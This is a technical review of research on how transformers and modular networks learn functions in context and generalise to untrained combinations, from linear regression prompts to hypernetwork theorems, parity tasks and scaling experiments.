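Experiments with numerical functions can avoid uncertainty about what a model was trained on. A researcher can train a model only on linear functions, test it on curves, and calculate the best score possible using only linear functions.

### The standard experiment

The usual set-up comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a transformer from scratch, without any text, on prompts of the form

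$$(x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}}).$$

The transformer has to output $f(x_{\text{query}})$. Every prompt uses a new function $f$, but all the functions come from one class. In the main experiment, these are linear functions, $f(x) = w^\top x$. Each input $x$ is a list of 20 random numbers, and $f$ multiplies each number by its own coefficient from the list $w$ and adds up the results. The prompt doesn't include $w$, so the transformer has to infer the 20 coefficients from the examples.

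Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, recovers the coefficients exactly from 20 noise-free examples. The transformer, which had 9.5 million weights, came close. Its squared error, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with 1 for always answering zero.

Memorising the training functions cannot explain this result. The transformer saw 32 million of them, and picking the closest would give an error of about 0.2. A version trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although picking the closest of those would give an error of about 0.5. The transformer had evidently learned a procedure for fitting linear functions that also worked on functions it had not seen in training.

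Garg and colleagues trained other transformers on decision trees and on small neural networks with ReLU units. The one trained on small networks could also learn linear functions from examples. Linear functions already belong to the class it was trained on, so this was not a jump to a new class. Two ReLU units are enough to build any linear function, because $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$.

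### Examples from another class

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers: one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (which square each input before weighting it) and one on small ReLU networks. They tested each transformer on the other two classes and compared its error with that of a model from its training class fitted directly to the examples in the prompt. As the prompts got longer, the transformer's error approached that of the fitted model. With a long prompt, a transformer trained on linear functions therefore predicts a quadratic function about as well as the best linear fit, which can be very inaccurate.

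Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the prompt contains the pairs −2 → 4, −1 → 1, 1 → 1 and 2 → 4, which come from $f(x) = x^2$. A model restricted to functions of the form $bx$ would fit the slope

$$b = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{-8 - 1 + 1 + 8}{10} = 0.$$

It would therefore answer 0 to everything. Its mean squared error on the four examples is (16 + 1 + 1 + 16)/4 = 8.5, and for the query 3 it answers 0 instead of 9. More examples would not rescue it. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, as they did in these experiments, the expected error of a slope $b$ is

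$$\mathbb{E}\big[(bx - x^2)^2\big] = b^2 + 3,$$

which is never below 3. The same calculation for quadratics with 20 inputs also gives an average of 3 per dimension, compared with the 0.0006 that Garg and colleagues measured on linear functions.

The transformers even reproduced a quirk of linear fitting. With 20 coefficients and exactly 20 examples, a linear fit passes through every example, even if no linear function describes the data. This requires extreme coefficients, which make its other predictions very poor. When Wang and colleagues tested the linear and quadratic transformers on unfamiliar classes, error spiked at exactly 20 examples. That spike is hard to explain unless the transformers were doing something very similar to a linear fit.

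Training on up to a million different linear functions did not improve the results on quadratics or ReLU networks. This is not surprising, because adding or composing linear functions only produces more linear functions. These operations cannot produce a quadratic, just as no sequence of reverses and shifts turns 4719 into 5820.

In a fairer test of recombination, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on all three classes and tested it on four unfamiliar ones, including sums of a linear and a quadratic function. It did about as well as the best transformer trained on a single class, which was the ReLU one in all four cases. A model that could add a linear function to a quadratic one should have done better on the sums, at least with enough examples. The transformer seems to have chosen whichever trained class fitted the prompt best.

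Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They start from an ideal Bayesian predictor, which judges how probable each task $t$ is after seeing $N$ examples:

$$P(t \mid \text{examples}) \propto \pi(t)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i, y_i \mid t).$$

Here $\pi(t)$ is the task's share of the training data. If a task never occurred in training, $\pi(t) = 0$ and the product is zero, however well the task fits the examples. An ideal predictor therefore cannot infer a new task from examples, but a real transformer only approximates an ideal predictor, and its errors can help it outside the training distribution.

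### More variety within one class

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found such a case. They used linear functions with ten coefficients and scaled each coefficient vector to length 1, so that every function is a point on a sphere. They trained only on functions from a cap around one pole and tested on functions from the whole sphere.

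An ideal Bayesian predictor trained on the cap would always choose coefficients inside it. Transformers trained on narrow caps behaved similarly, performing well inside the cap and poorly outside. But once the cap extended about 120° from the pole, the transformers performed equally well everywhere, including at the opposite pole. With noisy examples, the threshold was about 135°. The number of layers did not affect the threshold.

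A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, so training left out very little. However, the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. The missing functions are also closely related to the trained ones. Each is a trained function with its sign reversed, because the point opposite any missing point lies inside the cap.

Specialising also helped when prompts were short. Transformers trained on narrow caps then beat least squares on functions from their own cap, because they could rule out most coefficients in advance. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more models on between 4 and 2,048 functions each, and those trained on too few did poorly even on new functions from inside the cap.

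Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved a related result for a single, simplified attention layer. Suppose that half the training functions have the form $ax_1$ and the other half $bx_2$, so none uses both inputs. The proof implies that, with long enough prompts, the best-trained layer can still learn $3x_1 + 4x_2$ from examples. Its training covers coefficients in both directions, and nothing in the layer requires one of them to be zero. A layer trained only on $ax_1$ would recover the $3x_1$ term but miss the $4x_2$ term, leaving an expected squared error of 16.

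The general theorem replaces the two directions with two perpendicular subspaces, each with $r$ dimensions. A layer trained on both can handle a subspace at any angle between them, even though the training functions never came from there. If training covers only one subspace and the test subspace is tilted away from it by an angle $\theta$, the error with unlimited examples is

$$r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

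where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. With $r = 5$ and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, which is no better than always answering zero. Kwon and colleagues found nearly the same errors in a small GPT-2.

In the proof, generalisation depends on the span of the training functions, meaning every function that can be made by scaling and adding them. Larger transformers must also depend on something else, because even a narrow cap on Goddard's sphere contains ten independent directions, which are enough to build every linear function. If the span were sufficient, all the models trained on these caps would have succeeded everywhere on the sphere. The simplified layer cannot learn to favour coefficients inside a cap, because its prediction is always a weighted sum of the example outputs. A full transformer can, and apparently does until the cap is wide enough.

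A follow-up, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026), finds that variety also speeds up training. The error of these transformers usually stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, but it dropped sooner when they were trained on several kinds of function together. Kwon and colleagues proved that the simplified layer first learns the directions that the tasks share and then learns the others quickly.

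Both groups widened the range of training tasks within one family of functions. Goddard and colleagues say that all their main tasks are linear, and Kwon and colleagues say that their successful tests lie within the span of the training tasks. When Goddard and colleagues found a similar transition in small ReLU networks, the training and test functions were again of the same kind. A transformer in these experiments has to learn that any coefficients are possible, but widening the cap never adds a different kind of function, such as a quadratic, to its training.

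### Sums, products and compositions

The next step is to train on several base functions and test on combinations of them. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x, each multiplied by a random number. One transformer trained on these four and sin 3x, while another trained on the same four and one combination, such as a weighted sum of sin x and sin 2x. Both trained on five kinds of function and the same amount of data.

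The table gives the average squared error once the prompt contained at least 30 examples. It covers the six sums that neither transformer had trained on and a product that was also absent from training.

| Combinations of that type in training | Six untrained sums | sin x × cos 2x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.051 | 0.023 |
| One | 0.0017 | 0.0076 |
| Two | not reported | 0.0066 |
| Four | not reported | 0.0022 |
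| Random guessing | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both transformers had errors below 0.0001 on the base functions themselves, so learning those functions was not enough to combine them accurately. A single example of how to combine them cut the error on other sums by a factor of about 30. The error on products fell more slowly, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because products are harder to fit.

Compositions such as sin(2 cos x) were the hardest and needed 100,000 training steps instead of 50,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that the inner function changes the distribution of inputs to the outer one. In training, the inputs to sin 2x ranged at least from −π to π, but in sin(2 cos x) they range only from −1 to 1 and cluster near the two ends. The prompt also omits these intermediate values, giving only $x$ and the final result.

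Composition also differs mathematically from addition and multiplication. Learning a weighted sum of known functions only requires finding the weights, which is a linear problem. A product of two known functions has a fixed shape, so the only unknown is its scale. But in sin(2φ cos x), the unknown number φ changes the shape of the curve, and no short list of fixed curves can be scaled and added to produce every possible shape.

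Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in a pretrained language model, LLaMA-3 with 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on absolute values and squares alone, the model could not learn compositions of these from examples. When the fine-tuning also included some compositions, the model could learn others from examples.

The failure on sums seems to conflict with an experiment by Kwon and colleagues. They trained a small GPT-2 on three cosine curves of different frequencies, one curve per prompt, and it then handled every mixture of the three with negligible error. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues added a constant to each base function: −0.5 for sin x and cos x, and 1 for sin 2x and cos 2x. The constant identifies the frequency, so a transformer could learn to use it to pick a single function. A mixture of frequencies would then have a constant that never occurred in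 training. The transformer trained without combinations did best on the two sums whose parts share a constant, with errors of 0.0017 and 0.0048, compared with 0.061 on its worst pair. But the parts of those two sums also share a frequency, which may be why they were easy. The constants can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues used none and their transformer still did not add linear and quadratic functions properly.

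A user can make a composition easier by breaking it into steps. Tong and colleagues point out that a task with zero probability in training may still consist of steps that did occur there. If someone supplies the plan, the model can apply each familiar step to the previous result without having to identify the whole task from examples. Errors add up, so one unreliable step can make the final answer wrong. The theory takes the plan as given and does not explain how a model would find it.

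### Larger and pretrained models

The small transformers above trained on only a few classes of function. A large language model has trained on far more, and may have picked up a more general ability to infer functions. It appears to show this ability when it classifies sentences using made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". Wang and colleagues tested a numerical version of this task. A transformer trained on enough different labels could use new ones, but only while the rule behind the labels stayed linear. Training on more labels did not help when the rule became quadratic, so applying new labels to a familiar rule is much easier than learning a new rule.

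They also tested whether Llama-3, with 8 billion weights, could learn a random rule for sorting words into ten groups. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, although it did much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier example. A small transformer learned a simpler version of the task, so the task is learnable. But the rule depended on 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each word inside Llama-3, and would look arbitrary to anyone. This failure is weak evidence about more natural rules or the much stronger models available now.

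Pretrained models do better on smooth or jagged curves. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 noisy examples of a random curve. The curves came from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, with adjustable roughness. The models' errors generally approached those of a regression method given the distribution in advance.

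The errors were also well below those expected from copying the nearest example, but that is a weak baseline. Akata and colleagues report giving the noise the same variance as the curves, and with that much noise, always answering zero is at least as accurate as copying the nearest example. They also found that fine-tuning on smooth curves made the models' predictions more typical of smooth curves, so the kinds of functions a pretrained model tends to predict still depend on its training data.

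A model can predict a curve well without identifying the function behind it. The difference is visible in transformers pretrained to write a formula for a set of points. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) found that these models recovered far fewer formulas on problems outside their pretraining distribution. Even on familiar problems, one model predicted accurately without finding the true formula, because it could adjust many constants to fit the points.

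The broadest recent test uses short computer programs. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a programming language with five instructions. A model is given several strings of 0s and 1s with a hidden program's output for each, then predicts the output for a new string. They tested 105 model configurations, from 0.8 billion weights to frontier systems. The best answered 92% of the queries correctly, and larger models were generally more accurate.

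That is a high score for such a varied set of functions, but the functions may not have been new to the models. Many short programs do familiar things, such as copying a string or flipping its bits, and pretraining data contains a lot of code.

Ozelim and Zenil also compared the models' probabilities with those of an exact Bayesian predictor that considers every program on the list. Of the 46 systems whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from this predictor than random keystrokes were. This could simply be because the models gave different programs more weight, since they weren't told about the language. A more telling difference is that for every two tasks a model solved after seeing another example, it began to fail one that it had already solved. The Bayesian predictor began to fail only one for every nine, and always recovered it later.

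## What must the training tasks contain?

Suppose the letters a, b, p and q stand for hidden numbers, and a network learns from examples that a + p = 5 and b + q = 9. Every letter has appeared in training, but a + q could still be anything. If a = 1, p = 4, b = 2 and q = 7, then a + q is 8. If a = 3 and p = 2 instead, both examples still hold, but a + q is 10. Adding the example b + p = 6 determines the answer, because a + q must then be 5 + 9 − 6 = 8.

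More training on the original two sums would not have helped. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) calls such a rule underdetermined, meaning that conflicting solutions fit every training example. Several theorems give conditions under which any network of the right design that fits the training tasks also fits the untrained combinations.

### A theorem for summed modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved such a theorem for functions that combine by adding weights. They use two networks. The teacher defines the tasks, and the student learns to match the teacher's outputs. Both are linear hypernetworks, which produce the first layer of a small target network by adding up modules:

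$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z_m \Theta_m, \qquad f(x) = a^\top \psi\big(W(z)\,x\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\psi$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $a$ is a list of output weights shared by all tasks. The latent code $z$ sets how much of each module $\Theta_m$ a task uses. The student gets inputs and correct outputs for each task, but never the code or the modules. It must fit its own code $\hat z$ to each task while learning modules that work for all tasks.

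The theorem covers a student that fits the training tasks perfectly. Such a student can also fit every other combination of the teacher's modules, under these conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task (compositional support).
- No group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest (connected support). If (1,2) and (2,3) are both in training, they are connected because they share module 2, and a chain of such links has to join all the training combinations.
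- The student has as many modules and hidden neurons as the teacher.

In symbols, with $L$ for the average error on a task,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{train}}}\Big[\min_{\hat z} L(\hat z, z)\Big] = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \min_{\hat z} L(\hat z, z) = 0 \text{ for every } z.$$

There are also technical conditions. For example, the training inputs must cover the whole input space, and no two neurons within a module may have proportional weights.

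The number of training tasks can be small, although each task needs unlimited examples. If a type of task mixes $d$ modules in random amounts, the student needs only $d + 1$ tasks of that type. A chain of pairs, (1,2), (2,3) and so on, links $M$ modules with $M - 1$ types of task. Each pair needs three tasks, so $3(M-1)$ tasks are enough. For 20 modules that is 57 tasks, compared with more than a million possible subsets of the modules.

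The student does not have to learn the same modules as the teacher. If the teacher has modules A and B, the student could learn A + B and A − B, then produce A by adding half of each. Schug and colleagues proved that a student of matching size can solve every combination only if its modules are linear combinations of the teacher's modules of this kind, which they call linear identification. The training tasks therefore determine which functions the student can build, but not which modules it builds them from.

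### Why every module in training is not enough

Schug and colleagues illustrate connected support with six modules, used two at a time. Training covers the pairs (1,2), (2,3), (4,5) and (5,6). Every module appears in training, but a student that fits all four pairs will probably fail on (1,6). Adding the pair (3,4) fixes this, and the student can then solve any combination, including all six modules at once.

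The problem comes from the order of the hidden neurons. A target network adds up the contributions of its hidden neurons, so swapping two of them leaves the output unchanged. The student can therefore learn a module with its neurons in a different order from the teacher's. This is harmless until the student adds that module to another whose neurons are ordered differently.

The table shows a case with two hidden ReLU neurons and output weights of 1. The numbers are what each neuron receives for one input. The student has learned module 2 with its neurons swapped.

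| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, module 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Teacher, module 2 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Teacher, both | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Student, module 1 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| Student, module 2 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Student, both | 7 | −3 | 7 |

The student learns each module correctly but gets their sum wrong. Training on tasks that mix the two modules would expose the mismatch. In the six-module example, the pairs (1,2) and (2,3) force modules 1, 2 and 3 to order their hidden neurons the same way, and (4,5) and (5,6) do the same for modules 4, 5 and 6. But no training pair links the two groups, so their orders can differ. With 16 hidden neurons, there are about 21 trillion ways to match one order to the other, and all of them fit the training tasks equally well. Adding the pair (3,4) to the training tasks rules out all but one.

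A student with too many neurons can fail to generalise even when the training tasks are connected. Suppose the teacher has three modules and one hidden neuron, and training covers the pairs (1,2) and (2,3). A student with three hidden neurons could use one for modules 1 and 2 and another for modules 2 and 3. On either pair, one of these neurons adds an unwanted contribution from module 2, but the third neuron subtracts it, so the student fits both pairs exactly. If the modules contribute 2, −3 and 2 for some input, however, the teacher's output for all three together is ReLU(2 − 3 + 2) = 1, while the student's is ReLU(−1) + ReLU(−1) − ReLU(−3) = 0. Whether a set of training tasks is sufficient therefore depends partly on the size of the student.

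### Experiments with hypernetworks

Schug and colleagues first checked the theorem with a teacher that had six modules and 16 hidden neurons. Students recovered the modules well from connected tasks but noticeably less well from disconnected ones. Making the student slightly larger than the teacher helped, because it made the tasks easier to fit. But when each module was either fully in a task or absent, recovery got worse once the student had more than eight times as many hidden neurons or twice as many modules. Penalising large weights did not prevent this. When tasks mixed modules in continuously varying amounts, extra size did not seem to harm recovery.

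In a harder test, which they call the hyperteacher, the teacher generates several layers of weights and gives only a limited number of examples per task. They trained students by meta-learning on three quarters of the module combinations and tested them on the rest. Besides the linear hypernetwork, they tried a nonlinear one and two methods without separate modules, MAML and ANIL. MAML learns starting weights and adjusts them for each task, while ANIL shares all its features between tasks and adjusts only the final layer. The table gives accuracy for a teacher with eight modules when each training task used at most two.

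| Network | New examples of trained combinations | Held-out combinations | Four modules at once | Eight at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIL | 60% | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| MAML | 61% | 61% | 60% | 58% |
| Linear hypernetwork | 90% | 87% | 83% | 61% |
| Nonlinear hypernetwork | 97% | 96% | 78% | 33% |

The hypernetworks were almost as accurate on held-out combinations as on trained ones. MAML and ANIL also had similar accuracy on both, but it was much lower. They struggled to learn even the trained combinations, so this comparison is weak evidence that a network without modules cannot recombine what it learns. Redhardt and colleagues later had much more success with plain networks on similar tasks.

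The fall in accuracy with more modules doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem, which covers combinations of any size but assumes the best possible code for each task. In practice, the student has to search for the code by gradient descent, which changes it in small steps that reduce the error. Allowing more steps helped somewhat, so at least part of the problem lies in this search. Training on larger combinations also helped, and after training on up to four modules at a time, the nonlinear hypernetwork scored 84% on combinations of eight.

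When each training task used a single module, both hypernetworks scored only about 27% on held-out tasks. Schug and colleagues attribute this to disconnected support, since no training task links one module to another. However, the hypernetworks did equally badly on held-out tasks that used only one module. Inconsistent neuron order can't explain that, because such a task doesn't add modules together. If training never combined modules, a held-out single-module task would seem to require a module missing from training.

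Cleaner evidence comes from a small grid world where an agent earns rewards by collecting coloured objects. Each task sums at most three of eight hidden preference modules to set the value of each colour. The network sees examples of optimal behaviour and must predict the value of each action in a new layout. When Schug and colleagues split the modules into clusters and never combined modules from different clusters in training, the hypernetworks made larger errors on new combinations, even though the number of training combinations was about the same.

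In another grid world, each goal combined a maze, an object, an action and a quadrant of the map. Hypernetworks chose the optimal move more often than MAML or ANIL on new combinations, and leaving one quadrant out of training hurt the hypernetworks most. Oversized hypernetworks did about as well as smaller ones in both grid worlds, so matching the teacher's size may matter less outside the theorem's setting.

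### When training shows every step

A student in these experiments never sees what each module contributes. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks whose intermediate results are visible. Each task has $T$ steps, and each step applies one of $D$ operations to the input and the results so far, so there are $D^T$ possible tasks.

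They proved that some learner can handle all of them after training on

$$n \ge D \ln(100\,DT)$$

tasks chosen at random, with unlimited examples of each. Given enough examples of a new task, this learner identifies every step correctly with a probability of at least 98%. For $D = 10$ and $T = 5$, the bound is 10 × ln 5,000 ≈ 85.2, so 86 training tasks are enough for all 100,000.

Training can succeed with so few tasks because it only has to cover each operation at each step, not every combination of operations. The probability that $n$ random tasks all omit a particular operation from a particular step is $(1 - 1/D)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n/D}$. There are $DT$ pairings of an operation with a step, so the probability that any of them is missing is at most $DT e^{-n/D}$. When $n$ equals the bound, this is 1%. A designer who could choose the tasks would need only ten to cover every pairing,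 using operation 1 at every step of the first task, operation 2 at every step of the second, and so on.

The theorem assumes that the operations can be distinguished from examples. After the same earlier steps, any two operations must produce results whose distributions differ by at least some amount $c$, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This rules out some ordinary cases. For example, if one step sorts a list, sorting it again and leaving it alone give the same result, so the next step can't be identified from examples. The learner also needs at least $2\ln(100\,Tn)/c^2$ examples of each new task. With 86 training tasks, five steps and $c = 1/2$, the minimum is also 86.

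The learner in the proof is a statistical procedure designed for the purpose, so Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested transformers. They used parity functions, which take a string of $d$ bits and return 1 if an odd number of the bits at $k$ secret positions are 1. The transformer has to infer the positions from examples. There are 45 such functions when $d = 10$ and $k = 2$. Transformers trained only on final answers did little better than guessing on held-out functions, no matter how many of the others were in training.

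When the training answers included the running result after each secret position, transformers generalised almost perfectly. For example, for the string 10110 and the secret positions 1, 3 and 4, the answer is 1, 0, 1. Each step combines the previous result with one of $d$ bits, so there are only $d$ operations to learn per step. Without the intermediate results, the whole function is a single step, and every parity function counts as a separate primitive. With $d = 15$ and $k = 7$, training on about 122 functions gave over 95% accuracy on the remaining roughly 6,300. The theorem's bound for this case is 139.

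The choice of training functions mattered more than their number. With $d = 10$ and $k = 3$, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed from training every function whose secret positions included both 4 and 6, and the transformer still scored 96.2% on them. They then trained another transformer without the functions whose second secret position was 5. If the positions are in increasing order, as in their examples, this leaves 100 of the 120 functions in training. The transformer scored 45.6% on the missing ones, which is no better than guessing. Training on functions that use bit 5 at other steps did not carry over to the second step. A primitive here is an operation at a particular step, as in the theorem, even though a person would probably think of "use bit 5" as one skill.

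In similar experiments with arithmetic, models trained on a few hundred sequences of additions and multiplications generalised to more than 33 million. When the task was to translate a word through a chain of languages, the number of training tasks required grew in proportion to the length of the chain, much faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because errors accumulate along the chain, which the theorem does not account for because it assumes unlimited examples.

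### Building in the composition rule

A designer who already knows how the parts combine can build that rule into the network. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, study functions of the form

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where $z_k$ describes component $k$, $\varphi_k$ produces that component, and $C$ combines the results. In their experiments, $z_1$ and $z_2$ give the position, shape, size and colour of two figures, and $C$ places one figure in front of the other. The network receives these descriptions and has to draw the picture.

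Their theorem again requires compositional support, so every version of each figure must occur in training. It also requires every pixel of each version of the rear figure to be visible in at least one training picture. If the front figure always hides the left half of the one behind, the network cannot learn from training what that half looks like. More generally, the output of $C$ must respond to every dimension of a component somewhere among the training examples that contain it.

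Whether a training set is enough can depend on the network's design. Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks of similar size on pictures in which one figure varied while the other stayed almost fixed. They measured accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture. The network with the composition rule built in scored 0.957 on the trained kind of picture and 0.951 across all combinations. The ordinary network scored 0.948 and −0.50 on the same two measures. It could draw the full range when trained on random combinations, so it did not lack capacity.

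When the training set left out some positions of a figure, the compositional network's score fell to 0.895, with the errors concentrated at those positions. When the two figures were always so close together that parts of the rear one were never visible, the score fell to 0.589. But another version of the network, with transparent figures, scored 0.979 even though no training set could have met the theorem's conditions for it, so those conditions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

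### A condition that is both necessary and sufficient

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proposes a necessary and sufficient condition, with a proof verified in the proof checker Lean. The network's components must match the steps of some correct procedure for the task. On the training data, each component must also produce a single, distinct value for each intermediate result, so that it distinguishes different results without keeping irrelevant details.

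Li's example is a function of three bits that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The procedure first works out whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, then combines the result with $x_3$. Training contains six of the eight possible inputs:

| Input | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 | 001 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test inputs are 100 and 110. An ordinary network got both wrong in all 25 runs. Two misleading patterns in the training data could explain this. In those data, the output equals the middle bit whenever the input starts with 1, and also whenever it ends with 0. Either pattern gives the wrong answer for both test inputs. Li's network had a separate component for each step, and training added noise and a penalty to limit the first component's output to two values. It got both test inputs right in every run. Without either the separate components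 or the limit on the first component's output, accuracy fell to zero.

Accuracy also fell to zero when Li removed 001 and 011 from training. The training data still gave the first component all four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second component every pair of values it would need in the test. But in the four remaining examples, the output always equals the middle bit, so a network can fit them by copying that bit. Covering every input to every component is not enough if the intermediate results are hidden and a simpler function also fits the data.

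*Learning by Analogy* (2025) uses this kind of coverage as its condition for combining concepts in images. A model can produce "peacock eating rice" if each module involved has already received the inputs it needs, perhaps from "chicken eating rice". The condition is easier to meet when a task's parts interact sparsely, because a module with two inputs that can each take ten values has 100 cases to cover, while one with five such inputs has 100,000. The condition applies to the process that generates the data, and recovering that process from images and text requires further assumptions.

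The "necessary" half of Li's theorem excludes only a guarantee of generalisation. Li assumes that a network cannot provably generalise unless each component has already received all its test inputs in training, or something equivalent holds. A network that violates this condition might still give the right answers. The proof then takes the network's own computation as the correct procedure, so the two match automatically. Li concludes that designers need prior knowledge of a task's structure, but this doesn't follow from the proof, because a network could also arrive at a suitable structure through training.

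### Which solution does training find?

Schug and colleagues assume that the network fits the training tasks perfectly, but they do not guarantee that gradient descent will achieve this. Even a perfect fit may not be enough when the data are finite, because several solutions can fit the same data and training determines which one the network learns.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, work out which one it settles on for kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into fixed features and learns only how much weight to give each feature. Very wide neural networks behave much like this under some conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For an input with two components, the model's output on a trained pair is then

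$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2).$$

The last term lets the model memorise any training pair. This term is absent for an untrained pair, so the model can only add up a value for each component. With three or more components, the model can also use smaller combinations that appeared in training.

Some tasks are impossible for such a model, whatever the training set. Suppose A, B and C are equivalent to one another, and so are D, E and F. The model should score the untrained pairs (A,C) and (D,F) high, and (A,F) and (D,C) low. But because the model adds a value for each item, the first two scores must have the same total as the last two, $f_1(A) + f_1(D) + f_2(C) + f_2(F)$. The model therefore cannot infer A = C from A = B and B = C, though it can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because that only requires giving each item a rank and subtracting.

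Even when addition is the right rule, the model may not learn it exactly. In one example, two symbols stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and the model has to give their sum. Training includes only pairs in which at least one number is 0. This covers every symbol and is enough to determine all the sums, but the model also puts some weight on memorised pairs, which are no use on new ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that its answers on new pairs shrink by the factor

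$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S},$$

where $p$ is the number of values that training pairs with everything (here only 0, so $p = 1$) and $S$ measures how strongly the features represent each separate symbol. If each symbol has 40% of the representation and the pair has the other 20%, $m$ is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The model then answers 4 for 3 + 3. With three such values instead of one, $m$ rises to 0.86.

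Training data can also favour a shortcut. In another task, a context symbol determines which of two features decides the answer. Training covered every pairing of the context with a feature, which is enough for the right solution to exist. In the hardest version, however, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Depending on how they represented the inputs, kernel models either learned the right rule and scored 100% on new combinations, or relied on the context alone and scored 0%.

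Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same patterns in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on image versions of these tasks. The networks underestimated new sums, but less so when training included more pairs. On the hardest context task, they did worse than chance. These networks can represent rules that a kernel model cannot, so the theory describes what they tend to learn from such data rather than what they are able to learn.

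*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* predicts when each rule that the training examples determine will emerge during training, in both shallow and deep networks. So far, the theory covers only artificial worlds where the relations are additive and the researchers know them in advance.

It is also hard to tell whether real training data meet any of these conditions. Checking compositional or connected support requires a list of modules and a record of which tasks use them, and nobody has such a list for ordinary text. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that in language even the composition rule is unknown. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) extends this kind of theory to the written reasoning of language models, but there too the modules are hidden, and generalisation depends on whether training recovers something equivalent to them. A list of modules can also miss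 gaps in the training data. In the parity experiments, a list of every bit the transformer had used would have looked complete, but it would not have shown that bit 5 never came second.

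## Can scale replace built-in modules?

The designer of a linear hypernetwork decides in advance that functions combine by adding modules. A multilayer perceptron has no such rule built in. It is a plain stack of layers in which every neuron receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer below. If perceptrons also succeed on held-out compositions once they are large enough and have trained on enough tasks, designers may not need to build in modules.

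### Plain networks on composed tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained perceptrons on hyperteacher tasks. As before, the teacher sums a few modules into a small ReLU network, which the perceptron has to imitate. The teacher's network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, and the perceptron usually had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. The perceptron received the input and a task description as a single list of numbers, and its design did not separate the two.

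The scores are R² values, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving the average output. They rose as the number of training tasks grew, even in experiments that withheld 99.9% of the tasks. Out of a million tasks, that leaves 1,000 for training. The number of training tasks needed to score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and transformers needed fewer than perceptrons did.

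An experiment with a robot also suggests that the number of trained combinations matters more than their share. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. Its success rate on untrained commands was 85.1% with the full vocabulary, where it trained on 60 of 180 commands, and 29% with the smallest vocabulary, where it trained on 16 of 48.

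Larger perceptrons also did better, provided they had enough training tasks, even though a larger network can also memorise more. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that composition improved steadily with size, but analogical reasoning did not. Transformers of width 64 almost never learned it, those of width 128 or 256 often did, and at width 512 it became harder to learn again. Scale may therefore help networks recombine parts without helping with every kind of generalisation.

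### Six ways to describe a task

Redhardt and colleagues described the tasks in six ways to address the objection that the perceptron was simply told which modules to use. The simplest description was the list of module strengths itself. They also rotated this list, replaced it with a written instruction, or passed it through a network whose effect can be undone. An "interval shuffle" cut the range from 0 to 1 into pieces and rearranged them, so that 0.63 might become 0.23 while 0.71 became 0.91. The last description contained only examples of inputs and outputs.

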